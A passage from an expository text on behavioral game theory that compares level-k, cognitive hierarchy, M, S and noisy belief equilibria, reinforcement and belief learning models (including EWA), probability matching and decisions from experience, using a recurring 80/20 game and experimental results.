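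The reversal depends on the share s of players 2 who are level 2. L occurs (1 − s)/2 of the time, and U is the better action as long as this is above 0.2, which means s is below 60 percent. In that case, player 1's beliefs about her opponents are still wrong, but they lead her to the right action.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players less crude beliefs. A player who thinks k steps ahead believes that the others think between 0 and k − 1 steps ahead, and she is right about their relative proportions. The share of players at step k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues find that an average of 1.5 fits many games.

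With τ = 1.5, 22 percent of players are at step 0, 33 percent at step 1 and 25 percent at step 2. In the 80/20 game, those in the role of player 2 choose L and R with equal probability at steps 0 and 1 and choose R at higher steps, so L occurs 28 percent of the time. Every player 1 above step 0 chooses U, which brings the frequency of U to 89 percent. U pays about 22 on average and D about 14, so these choices are payoff monotone even though nobody's beliefs are correct.

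If τ rises to 2.5, opponents choose L only 14 percent of the time. Player 1 still chooses U at steps 1 to 3, because players at those steps underestimate how many opponents have worked out that R is better. Only players at step 4 and above switch to D. Overall, Player 1 chooses U 72 percent of the time, although U pays about 11 and D pays about 17. In this game, a population that thinks more steps does worse by the standard of payoff monotonicity.

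Economists apply both models mainly to people's first choices in a game, before they can learn from experience. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report that first choices often depart systematically from equilibrium and that these models often predict them better than equilibrium does.

One weakness of level-k is that its whole chain of reasoning depends on a single starting belief. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) compares two three-player games for which level-k predicts the same choices at each level. Actual play differed significantly between the games. The distinction between them was that the level-1 action was best against a much wider range of beliefs in one game than in the other.

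### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium works with ranges of beliefs and makes no assumption about how people arrive at them. It has two conditions:

π̂(a) < π̂(b) ⇒ σ(a) < σ(b)

π̂(a) < π̂(b) ⇔ π(a) < π(b)

M equilibrium has two conditions. The first is that players choose actions more often when they believe those actions are better. The second is that their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the others' actual play does. An M equilibrium consists of the largest set of choices and the largest set of beliefs for which every choice in the first set, paired with every belief in the second, satisfies both conditions. Goeree and Louis call beliefs that meet the second condition "consequentially unbiased". They reason that a player has no need to correct a belief if the correction would not change her choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting pays more whatever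 the other player does, so any belief about the other player's choice meets the second condition.

In the 80/20 game, the M-equilibrium choices form the monotone rectangle. The beliefs cover a larger area, 40 percent of all possible pairs, because player 1 may hold any belief that gives L a probability above 0.2 and player 2 any belief that gives U a probability above 0.5. If L occurs 30 percent of the time but player 1 thinks it occurs 70 percent of the time, she expects 56 from U and 6 from D instead of the correct 24 and 14, but U is still the better action.

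The level-k example with 12.5 percent L is not an M equilibrium. Player 1 believes that L is above the 20 percent threshold when it is below it, so her beliefs reverse the ranking of her actions' payoffs. People can be wrong about each other in an M equilibrium, but the two conditions together imply that they choose an action more often if its actual payoff is strictly higher. Goeree and Louis assume that beliefs and choices have settled, as they might towards the end of an experiment, so the theory could hold by then even if people reason in levels at first.

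Some games have several M equilibria. Goeree and Louis find three in a game of chicken, in which each player can stand firm or give way. If some players hold beliefs from one M equilibrium and some from another, their pooled choices may not belong to any M equilibrium. Goeree and Louis use this to explain the average choices in one of their experiments. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute with averages alone.

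Goeree and García-Pola object that M equilibrium allows too wide a range of behavior in some games and too narrow a range in others. If one action always pays $10 and another always pays nothing, hardly anyone would choose the second, but M equilibrium allows players to choose it up to half the time. Goeree and García-Pola also tested a symmetric game with three actions, here called Red, Blue and Yellow, in which M equilibrium allows only an even three-way split. The first three columns of numbers show a player's payoff against each of her opponent's actions. The expected payoffs are calculated using the frequencies in the last column.

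| Action | Against Red | Against Blue | Against Yellow | Expected payoff | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 20 | 100 | 61 | 14% |
| Blue | 40 | 40 | 80 | 59 | 38% |
| Yellow | 20 | 40 | 100 | 66 | 48% |

People chose Yellow, the best action, most often, but they chose Blue nearly three times as often as Red, even though Red paid two points more. A gap that small is easy to miss, and someone who has already settled on Yellow has little reason to work out which of the other two is worse.

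Their alternative, S equilibrium, therefore drops the ranking of inferior actions. Players must most often choose the action they believe is best, and that action must also be best given how others actually play. A parameter ε limits how often players choose an inferior action relative to the best one. In the 80/20 game, ε = 0.5 means that players choose the worse action less than half as often as the better one. The probability of U must then be above two thirds and that of L between 0.2 and one third, which reduces the predicted area from 15 percent to about 4 percent. Across their experiments, sets covering 5 percent of the possible choices contained 58 percent of the observed ones. This supports a claim about only the best action, which is weaker than payoff monotonicity.

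### Noisy belief equilibrium

Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, reverses the assumptions of QRE. In his noisy belief equilibrium, each player draws a random belief about how the other plays and then takes the best action against it. When each player has two actions, the beliefs must satisfy four axioms:

- Interior full support: if the other player mixes, beliefs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and if she always takes the same action, beliefs are correct.
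- Continuity: the distribution of beliefs changes smoothly with the other player's mix.
- Belief responsiveness: if the other player takes an action more often, the distribution of beliefs about that action shifts upwards.
- Unbiasedness: players overestimate and underestimate the probability of an action equally often, so the median belief is correct.

The randomness can stand for one person's changing guesses or for a population of people with different but fixed opinions.

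In the 80/20 game, player 1 chooses U whenever she believes that L has a probability above 0.2. If the true probability is exactly 0.2, half of her beliefs lie above it and she chooses U half the time. If the true probability is higher, her beliefs shift upwards and she chooses U more than half the time. Player 2 chooses L when she believes that U has a probability below 0.5, so she chooses R more often than L whenever the true probability of U is above 0.5. These are the inequalities that define the monotone rectangle. Friedman proves that noisy belief equilibrium and regular QRE allow the same outcomes in every two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing. Choice frequencies from one such game therefore cannot show whether people are unsure what others will do or careless in choosing.

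For a numerical example, Friedman suggests adding normally distributed noise to the log odds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the 80/20 game has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses U about 65 percent of the time and player 2 chooses L about 27 percent of the time. Roughly two thirds of player 1's beliefs about the probability of L then lie between 12 and 50 percent. She always chooses the action she thinks is best, which is D when she believes that probability is below 20 percent, as she does 35 percent of the time. U actually pays about 21 and D about 15, so her choices look like those of someone who knows the payoffs and sometimes makes mistakes.

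Noisy beliefs also produce the own-payoff effect. If X replaces the 80, player 1 prefers U when she believes the probability of L is above 20/(20 + X). Raising X lowers this threshold, so more of her beliefs lie above it and she chooses U more often.

Incorrect beliefs reverse the ranking in the level-k example because every player 1 overestimates the probability of L. Here the noise in beliefs is unbiased, so half of the players underestimate it. When L actually occurs 12.5 percent of the time, most players believe its probability is below 20 percent and choose D, so the ranking is not reversed.

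Most people can choose the worse action even when beliefs are accurate on average, because the majority's choice depends on the median belief rather than the mean. Suppose L occurs 15 percent of the time, so U pays 12 on average and D pays 17. If 70 percent of players 1 believe L occurs about 21 percent of the time and the rest believe it almost never occurs, their average belief is correct, but 70 percent of them choose U, the worse action.

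### Rescaled payoffs and dominated actions

The two theories make different predictions when the scale of payoffs changes. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best action against each belief unchanged, so the choice probabilities in a noisy belief equilibrium stay the same. In the example above, U stays at 65 percent and L at 27 percent. Under the logit rule, multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If λ = 0.1, U falls from 72 to 53 percent and L from 29 to 20 percent.

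Friedman shows that no regular rule can keep choice probabilities unchanged both when a constant is added to all payoffs and when all payoffs are doubled. Suppose adding a constant leaves a rule's probabilities unchanged. The rule then gives the same probabilities for payoffs of 6 and 4 as for payoffs of 4 and 2. Doubling payoffs of 3 and 2 therefore has the same effect as raising the better one from 3 to 4, and responsiveness requires this to make the better action more likely. Under a rule based on payoff ratios, doubling changes nothing, but adding a positive constant to both payoffs makes the better action less likely.

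Experiments on the effect of payoff scale have had mixed results. Friedman cites McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, who found no effect in asymmetric matching pennies, and other studies that found effects in centipede and ultimatum games. He accepts that complete insensitivity to scale may be too extreme an assumption for some settings.

Dominated actions distinguish the theories more clearly. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever a player believes, so players never cooperate in a noisy belief equilibrium, though they sometimes do in QRE. Noisy beliefs alone therefore can't explain the 20 to 25 percent cooperation in the experiment by Russell Cooper and co-authors.

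Friedman therefore adds trembles, meaning that with a fixed probability a player ignores her beliefs and picks an action at random. The model then does well in a traveler's dilemma with amounts between 180 and 300. If players tremble a quarter of the time, it predicts average amounts of 196 when the transfer is 180 and 276 when it is 5. Goeree and Holt observed 201 and 280. The model does less well in the prisoner's dilemma, where 22 percent cooperation would require players to choose at random 44 percent of the time.

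Trembles are also assumed to be equally likely however much they reduce a player's payoff. In a trust game from Goeree and Holt's experiments, player 1 can take a safe payoff or let player 2 choose between two outcomes. In one version, player 2 earns 70 points from the better outcome and 10 from the worse one, and in another she earns 70 and 68. People in the role of player 2 chose the worse outcome more often when it gave them only 2 points less. Player 2 moves last and has nothing to predict, so false beliefs about player 1 cannot explain this difference. It is good evidence that some errors arise in choosing and depend on how much the player loses by making them.

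Friedman also suggests a direct test, which amounts to giving each player in the 80/20 game a third action. Player 2's new action always loses her 20 points. Player 1's new action also loses 20 points, unless player 2 takes hers, in which case player 1 receives a prize. If players best respond to noisy beliefs, player 2 never takes her new action and player 1 knows this, so the size of the prize doesn't affect behaviour. Under QRE, player 2 sometimes takes it by mistake, so the size of the prize does affect behaviour.

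A model can also include both kinds of error. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer propose truncated QRE in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In this model, players follow logit rules with different sensitivities to payoffs, and they underestimate how sensitive the others are. The paper links the model to cognitive hierarchy, in which players also underestimate their opponents.

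### Whether beliefs can excuse any choice

If researchers may assume any beliefs they like, they can justify any action that isn't strictly dominated. Each of the four actions in the 80/20 game is best against some belief, so a suitable mixture of beliefs can reproduce any choice frequencies. Haile and colleagues raised much the same objection to QRE with unrestricted shocks.

Goeree and García-Pola show that level-k has this problem if researchers can choose the shares of the levels freely. In their example, two players choose A or B and earn nothing if they match. If they differ, the one who chose A earns 2 and the other earns 1. A level-1 player chooses A because, against an opponent who is equally likely to choose A or B, it pays 1 on average and B pays only 0.5. A level-2 player expects A and chooses B. A researcher who observes A 83 percent of the time can conclude that 83 percent of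 players are level 1 and 17 percent are level 2.

Restricting the levels to a Poisson distribution solves this. The probability of A is then (1 + x − x²)/2, where x is the share of level-0 players, so it lies between 50 and 62.5 percent. Payoff monotonicity allows anything between 50 and 66.7 percent in the same game. A theory that restricts beliefs can therefore be at least as easy to refute as one that assumes correct beliefs. The unbiasedness axiom has the same effect on noisy belief equilibrium in the 80/20 game.

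Theories with tight restrictions sometimes fail. Goeree and Louis ran five versions of an asymmetric matching-pennies game that differed only in constants added to the payoffs, which left the best responses unchanged. Level-k, cognitive hierarchy, logit QRE and noisy belief equilibrium all predict identical play in the five versions, but choices differed significantly. Average choices all lay within the M-equilibrium set, though M equilibrium does not explain why they varied within it.

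Researchers can also ask people what they expect others to do and pay them for accurate answers. They can then test separately whether beliefs take the form a theory assumes and whether choices follow those beliefs. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017), participants predicted how other people had played. Many expected a few naive players along with others who best respond to them, which is closer to cognitive hierarchy than to the level-k assumption that all opponents reason alike. In Goeree and García-Pola's experiments, the best response to 78 percent of stated beliefs was also the best response to actual play, although the data rejected the exact beliefs that level-k and QRE assume in every game.

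## The view that people repeat what has paid off

A person can come to favour the better-paying action just by noticing how well she did, without studying the payoff table or forming any opinion about the other players. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which says that an action becomes more likely after it has led to a good result. On this view, choices follow the payoffs that people have experienced, and they follow actual expected payoffs only to the extent that those experienced payoffs do.

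Psychologists turned the law into formulas in the 1950s. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) recount in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* that early experiments on simple games contradicted Nash equilibrium but not these learning models. Larger and more varied data later contradicted the models too, and interest faded until economists returned to the idea in the 1990s. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) studied three games with similar equilibria. Play approached the equilibrium in only two of them, and simple learning rules tracked people's choices well.

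### Adding up rewards

In Roth and Erev's basic rule, which economists call cumulative reinforcement, a player keeps a running total for each action. After each round, she adds her payoff to the total for the action she took and leaves the other totals unchanged. Her probability of taking an action in the next round is that action's total divided by the sum of all the totals. Payoffs cannot be negative under this rule, so researchers first subtract the lowest payoff in the game from all of them.

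In the 80/20 game, player 1 earns 80 if the players choose U and L, 20 if they choose D and R, and nothing otherwise. If her totals for U and D both start at 50 and she earns 80 with U, the totals become 130 and 50, and her probability of choosing U rises from 50 to 72 percent. If she chooses U and earns nothing, the probability does not change.

How do the probabilities move on average? Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Let p now stand for the probability of B and Q for the sum of the two totals. If the player takes B and earns x, p rises by (1 − p)x/(Q + x). If she takes A and earns x, p falls by px/(Q + x). She takes B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in p is

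p(1 − p) × [average of x/(Q + x) for B − average of x/(Q + x) for A].

Once Q is large compared with a single payoff, x/(Q + x) is close to x/Q, and the expected change is roughly

p(1 − p) × [π(B) − π(A)] / Q.

The probability p of choosing the better action, B, therefore rises on average. It rises slowly when p is near zero, because the player rarely takes B and so rarely earns anything from it, and also when p is near one, because it has little room left to rise. Learning also slows over time, because Q keeps growing while the payoffs stay the same size.

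Early on, the approximation can give the wrong sign. If player 2 chooses L 30 percent of the time, U pays 24 on average and D pays 14. But while Q is small, a reward of 80 moves the probabilities less than four times as much as a reward of 20. In the exact formula, the term for U is 24/(Q + 80) and the term for D is 14/(Q + 20). The term for D is larger whenever Q is below 64, so a player with little experience will on average drift towards D, the worse action.

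### Gaining share and having the larger share

Under this rule payoff monotonicity applies, at best, to growth. The better action gains share, but nothing guarantees that it has the larger share.

Suppose player 1 starts with totals of 200 for each action, and player 2 chooses only R for the first 44 rounds. U earns nothing, D earns 20 each time it is chosen, and on average D's total reaches 800. Player 1 then chooses U 20 percent of the time. If player 2 switches to choosing L 30 percent of the time, U becomes the better action, and the probability that player 1 chooses it rises in the next round by an expected 0.2 × 0.8 × 10/1000, or 0.16 of a percentage point. If every round goes as it does on average, U takes about 565 rounds to become as likely as D. Until then, player 1 still chooses the worse action more often, even though the better one is becoming more likely, so an experimenter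 who stopped after 200 rounds would record a violation of payoff monotonicity.

The lead eventually disappears if payoffs stay constant, because U's total grows faster in proportion than D's. In a game, payoffs seldom stay constant, since the other player is learning too. If the 80/20 game starts inside the payoff-monotone rectangle, with U above 50 percent and L between 20 and 50 percent, U's share rises and L's falls until L drops below 20 percent. From then on D pays more and U's share falls, but U can remain the more common action for a long time. The frequencies always move toward the higher-paying actions, yet for part of the time a lower-paying action is the more common one.

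### Averages, beliefs and payoffs that players missed

Averaging the rewards removes the advantage that an action has simply from frequent use. In the version that Erev and colleagues use, a player keeps an estimate v(a) of what each action pays and, after taking an action and earning x, replaces v(a) with

(1 − w)v(a) + wx,

where w is between 0 and 1. She chooses by the logit rule, with these estimates in place of expected payoffs. If w is small and conditions are stable, each estimate settles near the action's true expected payoff, and the better action then has the larger share. If w is large, a few bad rounds are enough to reverse the ranking. With w = 0.25, an estimate of 24 for U falls to 18 after one round without a reward and to 13.5 after two, which is less than the 14 that D pays. She then tries U less often, so the mistake takes longer to correct. Sarin and Vahid propose a similar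 model with only one parameter, in which players go by their subjective assessments of what each strategy pays, without forming any probabilities.

In belief learning, players keep track of their opponents' actions instead of their own rewards. Under stochastic fictitious play, a player assumes that her opponent will choose each action with a probability equal to its past frequency. She then calculates the expected payoff of each of her own actions and chooses among them using the logit rule. If the frequencies of both players' actions converge, their beliefs become correct and play reaches a logit equilibrium.

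Here a player can start choosing the better action less often, while still choosing it more often than the other action. Suppose player 1 has λ = 0.1 and at first believes that L has a probability of one half. She expects 40 from U and 10 from D, and chooses U 95 percent of the time. By the time she has learned that the true probability of L is 30 percent, she chooses U only 73 percent of the time, though U was the better action throughout.

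Belief learning is closely related to reinforcement, though the two look quite different. If player 2 has chosen L in three rounds out of ten, a belief learner expects 0.3 × 80 = 24 from U. She would get the same number by averaging what U paid, or would have paid, in each of the ten rounds. A belief learner therefore acts as if every action earned its payoff in every round, even when she chose something else.

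Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined both kinds of learning in one formula, usually abbreviated to EWA. Each action has an attraction A(a), and a logit rule turns attractions into probabilities. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, give the update as follows, where x(a) is what the action paid or would have paid in the round:

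- For the action taken, the new attraction is [φN·A(a) + x(a)] / N′.
- For every other action, it is [φN·A(a) + δx(a)] / N′.
- N, the weight of past experience, becomes N′ = φ(1 − κ)N + 1.

The parameter δ is the weight on forgone payoffs, and φ sets how much of the past a player retains. The attractions are running totals when κ is one and averages when κ is zero.

| δ | κ | φ | Resulting rule |
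|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any | Cumulative reinforcement, with a logit response |
| 0 | 0 | any | Averaged reinforcement |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fictitious play, with all past rounds counting equally |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Response to the opponent's last action only |

The value of δ can decide which action looks better. Suppose player 1 takes U in five rounds, all of which are R, and D in the next five, three of which are L. She has earned nothing with U and 40 with D. But U would have paid 240 in the rounds when she chose D, and D would have paid 100 in the rounds when she chose U. If she adds up these payoffs without forgetting, U's total is 240δ and D's is 40 + 100δ, so U's total is higher only if δ is above two sevenths.

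It also decides whether habits can hold a ranking in place. EWA averages run over all rounds, so in a round when the player takes something else, an action is credited with only a fraction δ of what it would have paid. If κ = 0 and the frequencies σ(a) have settled, an action's attraction is therefore about

π(a) × [δ + (1 − δ)σ(a)].

With δ = 0, frequent use raises an action's attraction as much as a high payoff does. Against 30 percent L, a player 1 with λ = 0.3 can settle into choosing D about 98 percent of the time, because U, the better action, has almost no attraction when she hardly ever tries it. With δ = 1, the attractions equal the expected payoffs, so she must choose the better action more often. For values of δ between 0 and 1, the better of two actions is sure to be chosen more often if δ is larger than the worse payoff divided by the better one, here 14/24, or 0.58. Whether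 experience leads to payoff-monotone choices therefore depends a good deal on how much weight people give to the payoffs they missed.

All this assumes that the opponent plays each action with a fixed frequency. When everyone learns by EWA, play may never settle. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021) distinguishes games in which EWA players converge to a Nash equilibrium, games in which they settle elsewhere, and games in which they cycle or move chaotically forever.

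### Probability matching

In well-known learning experiments with a single player, people often fail to maximize their payoff. The player guesses, round after round, which of two lights will come on. One of them comes on 70 percent of the time, in no pattern. The best strategy is to guess that light every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. But people often guess it only about 70 percent of the time, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Someone who does this is right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Better pay may weaken the habit.

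Matching violates maximization, but it satisfies payoff monotonicity when correct guesses of either light earn the same reward. If a correct guess earns a dollar, guessing the common light earns 70 cents on average and guessing the rare one earns 30 cents, and someone who matches guesses the common light more often. If a correct guess of the rare light earned three dollars, guessing it would earn 90 cents on average, and someone who kept matching the frequencies would choose the worse guess more often.

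Some learning rules from the 1950s produce matching. Suppose a person moves her probability of guessing the common light a tenth of the way towards one whenever that light comes on, and a tenth of the way towards zero whenever the other light does. If the common light comes on 70 percent of the time and her probability of guessing it is p, the expected change in p is 0.1 × (0.7 − p), so p settles around 70 percent and stays there however long she plays.

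Cumulative reinforcement has no such resting point, but it can look the same over a short experiment. Suppose each guess starts with a total of 10 and a correct guess adds 1. On average, the common light reaches 70 percent of guesses after about 80 rounds and 90 percent after about 800. An experimenter who stopped at round 80 would mistake someone slowly learning to maximize for someone matching. Pooling different people's guesses can also look like matching, for instance when four people in ten always guess the common light and the other six choose by coin toss.

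### Which rule fits play in games

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added a new experiment. They checked how well learning rules fitted each experiment after the fact and, as a harder test, simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement rule with one parameter robustly beat the equilibrium predictions, and allowing for forgetting improved it.

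Camerer and Ho used three data sets, including data from constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They estimated parameters on part of the data and predicted the rest. Their 1997 working paper puts δ at around one half in general, so a dollar a player missed out on counted about as much as fifty cents she received. Reinforcement rules often fit the estimation data better than belief learning did, but predicted the held-out data less well. The combined rule generally beat both, though belief models sometimes did better.

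By the threshold above, a δ of one half would guarantee the right ranking of two actions only if the better one paid at least twice as much as the worse. But δ is not the same in every game. Camerer, Ho and Chong plot estimates from 20 data sets, and these are scattered over the whole range of the model. Many of the games with mixed equilibria are close to averaged reinforcement, where δ is low. They report that across about 40 data sets EWA often predicts better than either special case, except in games with mixed equilibria, where reinforcement does equally well.

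A model whose parameters change from game to game is of little help with a new game. Camerer, Ho and Chong therefore replaced all but one of the parameters with functions of the player's experience. The weight a player gives to past experience, φ, falls when an opponent does something surprising. If the opponent has made the same choice nine times and then switches, φ drops from 1 to 0.19, and the player nearly starts afresh. In *Functional EWA*, they compared this version with other models on seven games, and they later added three. This version and the original EWA generally predicted best. Belief learning predicted worst of the learning models, but still better than quantal response equilibrium.

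Erev and colleagues noticed that equilibrium had predicted play much less accurately in some experimenters' games than in others', so the choice of games could have determined which model did best. They drew 40 two-by-two constant-sum games at random from those with a unique mixed equilibrium. Each pair of players knew the payoffs and played one game 500 times for 4 cents a win. The researchers estimated the models' parameters from 30 of the games, each played by one pair. They then tested the models' predictions on the other ten, each played by nine pairs in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh. The errors below are mean squared differences between the predicted share of choices for an action and each player's actual share over all 500 rounds.

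| Model | Error in the 30 games | Error in the 10 new games |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged reinforcement | 0.0223 | 0.0274 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 0.0239 | 0.0287 |
| EWA | 0.0211 | 0.0284 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.0389 | 0.0572 |

EWA, which has the most parameters, fitted the first 30 games best but was no longer the best in the new games. There, differences between players in the same game add 0.0255 to every model's error, and no single prediction could remove that amount. It makes up most of the error for the three learning rules but less than half for equilibrium. Without it, the predictions of averaged reinforcement are off by about 4 percentage points for the average player, and those of equilibrium by about 18.

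Erev and colleagues also calculate how many other pairs one would have to watch to predict a new pair as well as a model does. Over all 500 rounds, the number is almost 14 for averaged reinforcement, about 9 for EWA, and less than one for equilibrium. Equilibrium predicts better as players gain experience, but even in the last 100 rounds its number is only 1.4.

None of this tests payoff monotonicity directly, but the average frequencies for the ten games allow a rough check. In the last 100 rounds, players in 18 of the 20 roles more often chose the action that paid better against their opponents' average play. In the other two roles, the actions' chances of winning differed by at most about two percentage points. This pattern favours the view that people choose better-paying actions more often, but it does not show how they come to do so, because both the logit equilibrium and learning rules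 that average payoffs would lead us to expect it.

### Differences between people that look like learning

To test whether researchers can tell these rules apart, Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known learning rules and applied four standard estimation methods to the results. All four methods had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data. James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the causes of this difficulty by simulating EWA bidders in auctions and measuring how much each parameter affects the attractions.

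Researchers often estimate a single set of parameters for everyone. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, found that if people differ, this can severely bias the results towards reinforcement and against belief learning, both in goodness of fit and in the weights that a combined model gives to the two.

Suppose, for example, that nobody learns, and that half the players choose U 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time. In the pooled data, someone who has just chosen U chooses it again with probability 0.68, and someone who has just chosen D switches to U with probability 0.32. The last choice predicts the next one because it is evidence of which group the player belongs to. A reinforcement rule can fit this pattern, since a player's own past choices determine which totals grow. A belief-learning rule cannot, because it uses only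 the opponent's past choices.

Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, had also warned that ignoring differences between people can seriously bias the estimates. In partial reply, Camerer, Ho and Chong penalize EWA for its extra parameters. They also cite Salmon, as well as Cabrales and García-Fontes, for the claim that if a simpler rule had generated the data, EWA estimates would generally reveal it, at least in many games and with reasonable samples. Salmon's own conclusion is much less encouraging. Camerer, Ho and Chong concede that differences between people lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, which may explain why low values so often fit there.

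That concession matters because low values of δ are the main evidence that people neglect forgone payoffs in such games. The finding that learning rules predict average play in new games better than equilibrium does is more secure, because a biased estimate of how people learn would, if anything, make the predictions worse. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, their review of the theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) largely left out comparisons between learning models, mostly for lack of space but partly because of what Salmon and Wilcox had found.

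People may change the rule they use to make decisions as they go along. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, a follow-up experiment, Salmon collected additional kinds of data and found support for this idea.

Belief learning may also have done worse in some of these comparisons because researchers had to guess players' beliefs. In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter asked players for their beliefs in each of 60 rounds of a two-by-two constant-sum game. A logit-style response to the stated beliefs described individual players' choices better than reinforcement learning or EWA did.

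Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, questions the usual assumption that the money a player earns is what she cares about. If a second ten dollars pleases her less than the first, a learning rule based on dollar amounts will be wrong about how strongly each outcome reinforced her choice, and this error can distort the estimates of how she learns. Erev and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their 40 games by making every prize 4 cents and varying only the chance of winning it.

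## The view that people rely on a few past outcomes

In some very simple experiments, people with hundreds of rounds of practice still choose the action that pays less on average most of the time. Someone who averaged all the payoffs she had seen would, given enough of them, come to prefer the better-paying action. One explanation is that people recall only a few past outcomes before each choice and take the action that did better in those cases. A small sample often misses a rare outcome, so people who choose this way tend to favour the action that pays better most of the time, even if it pays less on average.

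Relying on a few past outcomes challenges payoff monotonicity more directly than random error does. People who make random errors still choose the better action more often than the worse one, but people who rely on small samples can choose the worse action more often, and further practice won't necessarily change that.

### A gamble that wins one time in ten

Suppose a person chooses between 3 points for sure and a gamble that pays 32 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 3.2 points on average, so under payoff monotonicity she takes it more than half the time. If she recalls k draws of the gamble, h of them wins, she remembers an average of 32h/k and takes the gamble if this is above 3.

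| Draws recalled | Wins needed | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 11 | 2 | 30% |
| 21 | 2 | 64% |
| 22 | 3 | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 75% |

With ten draws or fewer, one win is enough, because 32 spread over ten draws is still 3.2. The chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, with five draws and 65 percent with ten. With eleven draws, a single win averages 2.9, so she needs two wins, and the chance of that is 30 percent. The chance drops again between 21 and 22 draws, when two wins stop being enough.

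The jumps would be hard to see in a group of people who recall different numbers of draws. If every sample size from one to ten were equally common, the group would take the gamble 41 percent of the time. Larger samples lead people to choose the gamble more often, but only slowly, because its advantage is small compared with how much its payoff varies.

A rare loss has the opposite effect. If a person chooses between losing 3 for sure and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32, five recalled draws from the gamble contain no loss 59 percent of the time. She then takes the gamble, though its average loss, 3.2, is larger.

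However, small samples reverse the ranking only when an event is rare relative to the size of the sample. In the 80/20 game, U is the better action for player 1 when player 2 chooses L 30 percent of the time. If player 1 recalls one past round and what both actions would have paid in it, she chooses U 30 percent of the time. This rises to 51 percent if she recalls two rounds and 76 percent if she recalls four.

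### Learning from unmarked buttons

Greg Barron and Ido Erev published the founding experiment in 2003. Participants saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and did not know what either would pay. They pressed one in each of 200 or 400 rounds and saw a payoff after each press. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) gives the results for four of the choices.

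| Safe button | Risky button | Risky button's average | Share choosing the risky button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 with probability 0.1 | 3.2 | 28% |
| −3 | −32 with probability 0.1 | −3.2 | 60% |
| 9 | 10 with probability 0.9 | 9 | 56% |
| −9 | −10 with probability 0.9 | −9 | 37% |

In the first two rows, which come from the 400-round conditions, people more often chose the button that paid less on average. All four results fit the idea that people gave too little weight to the rare event, which is the 32 in the first two rows and getting nothing in the last two. A dislike of risk could explain the first row, and a taste for risk when facing losses could explain the second, but the last two rows show the opposite pattern, with more risk-taking for gains than for losses.

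Psychologists call this underweighting of rare events. It surprised them because people who read a description of a gamble usually overweight them. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choices between described gambles, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations directly. Half of the 100 students read the payoffs and probabilities of each option. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked, at no cost and for no reward, and then made a single choice for real money. In each group, 25 people faced each problem.

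| Higher-paying option | Other option | Chose the higher-paying option after reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for sure | −32 with probability 0.1 | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for sure | −4 with probability 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
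| 32 with probability 0.025 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

Experience helped people choose better in the first and fourth problems, where readers gave too much weight to a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. It hurt them in the other four, and in each of those most people who had sampled chose the option that paid less. The options differed by at most 0.2 points on average, and a point was worth two cents, so the mistakes cost little.

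The students who sampled took a median of 15 draws, about seven from each button. A one-in-ten event fails to appear in seven draws 48 percent of the time. In the problem with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. One of the 19 students who saw it less often than its probability would suggest chose the gamble, compared with four of the six who saw it at least that often. Recent draws also seemed to count for more. The average payoffs in the second half of a person's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

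These students may therefore have followed the payoffs they had experienced closely. Their samples were small because they stopped pressing, and they needn't have forgotten any outcomes. Barron and Erev's participants had far more practice, but bad early outcomes could still have led someone to avoid a button before she learned what it paid. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Experimenters rule it out by showing people the forgone payoff in every round, so that everyone sees the same outcomes whatever they choose.

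### When experience leads to the better action

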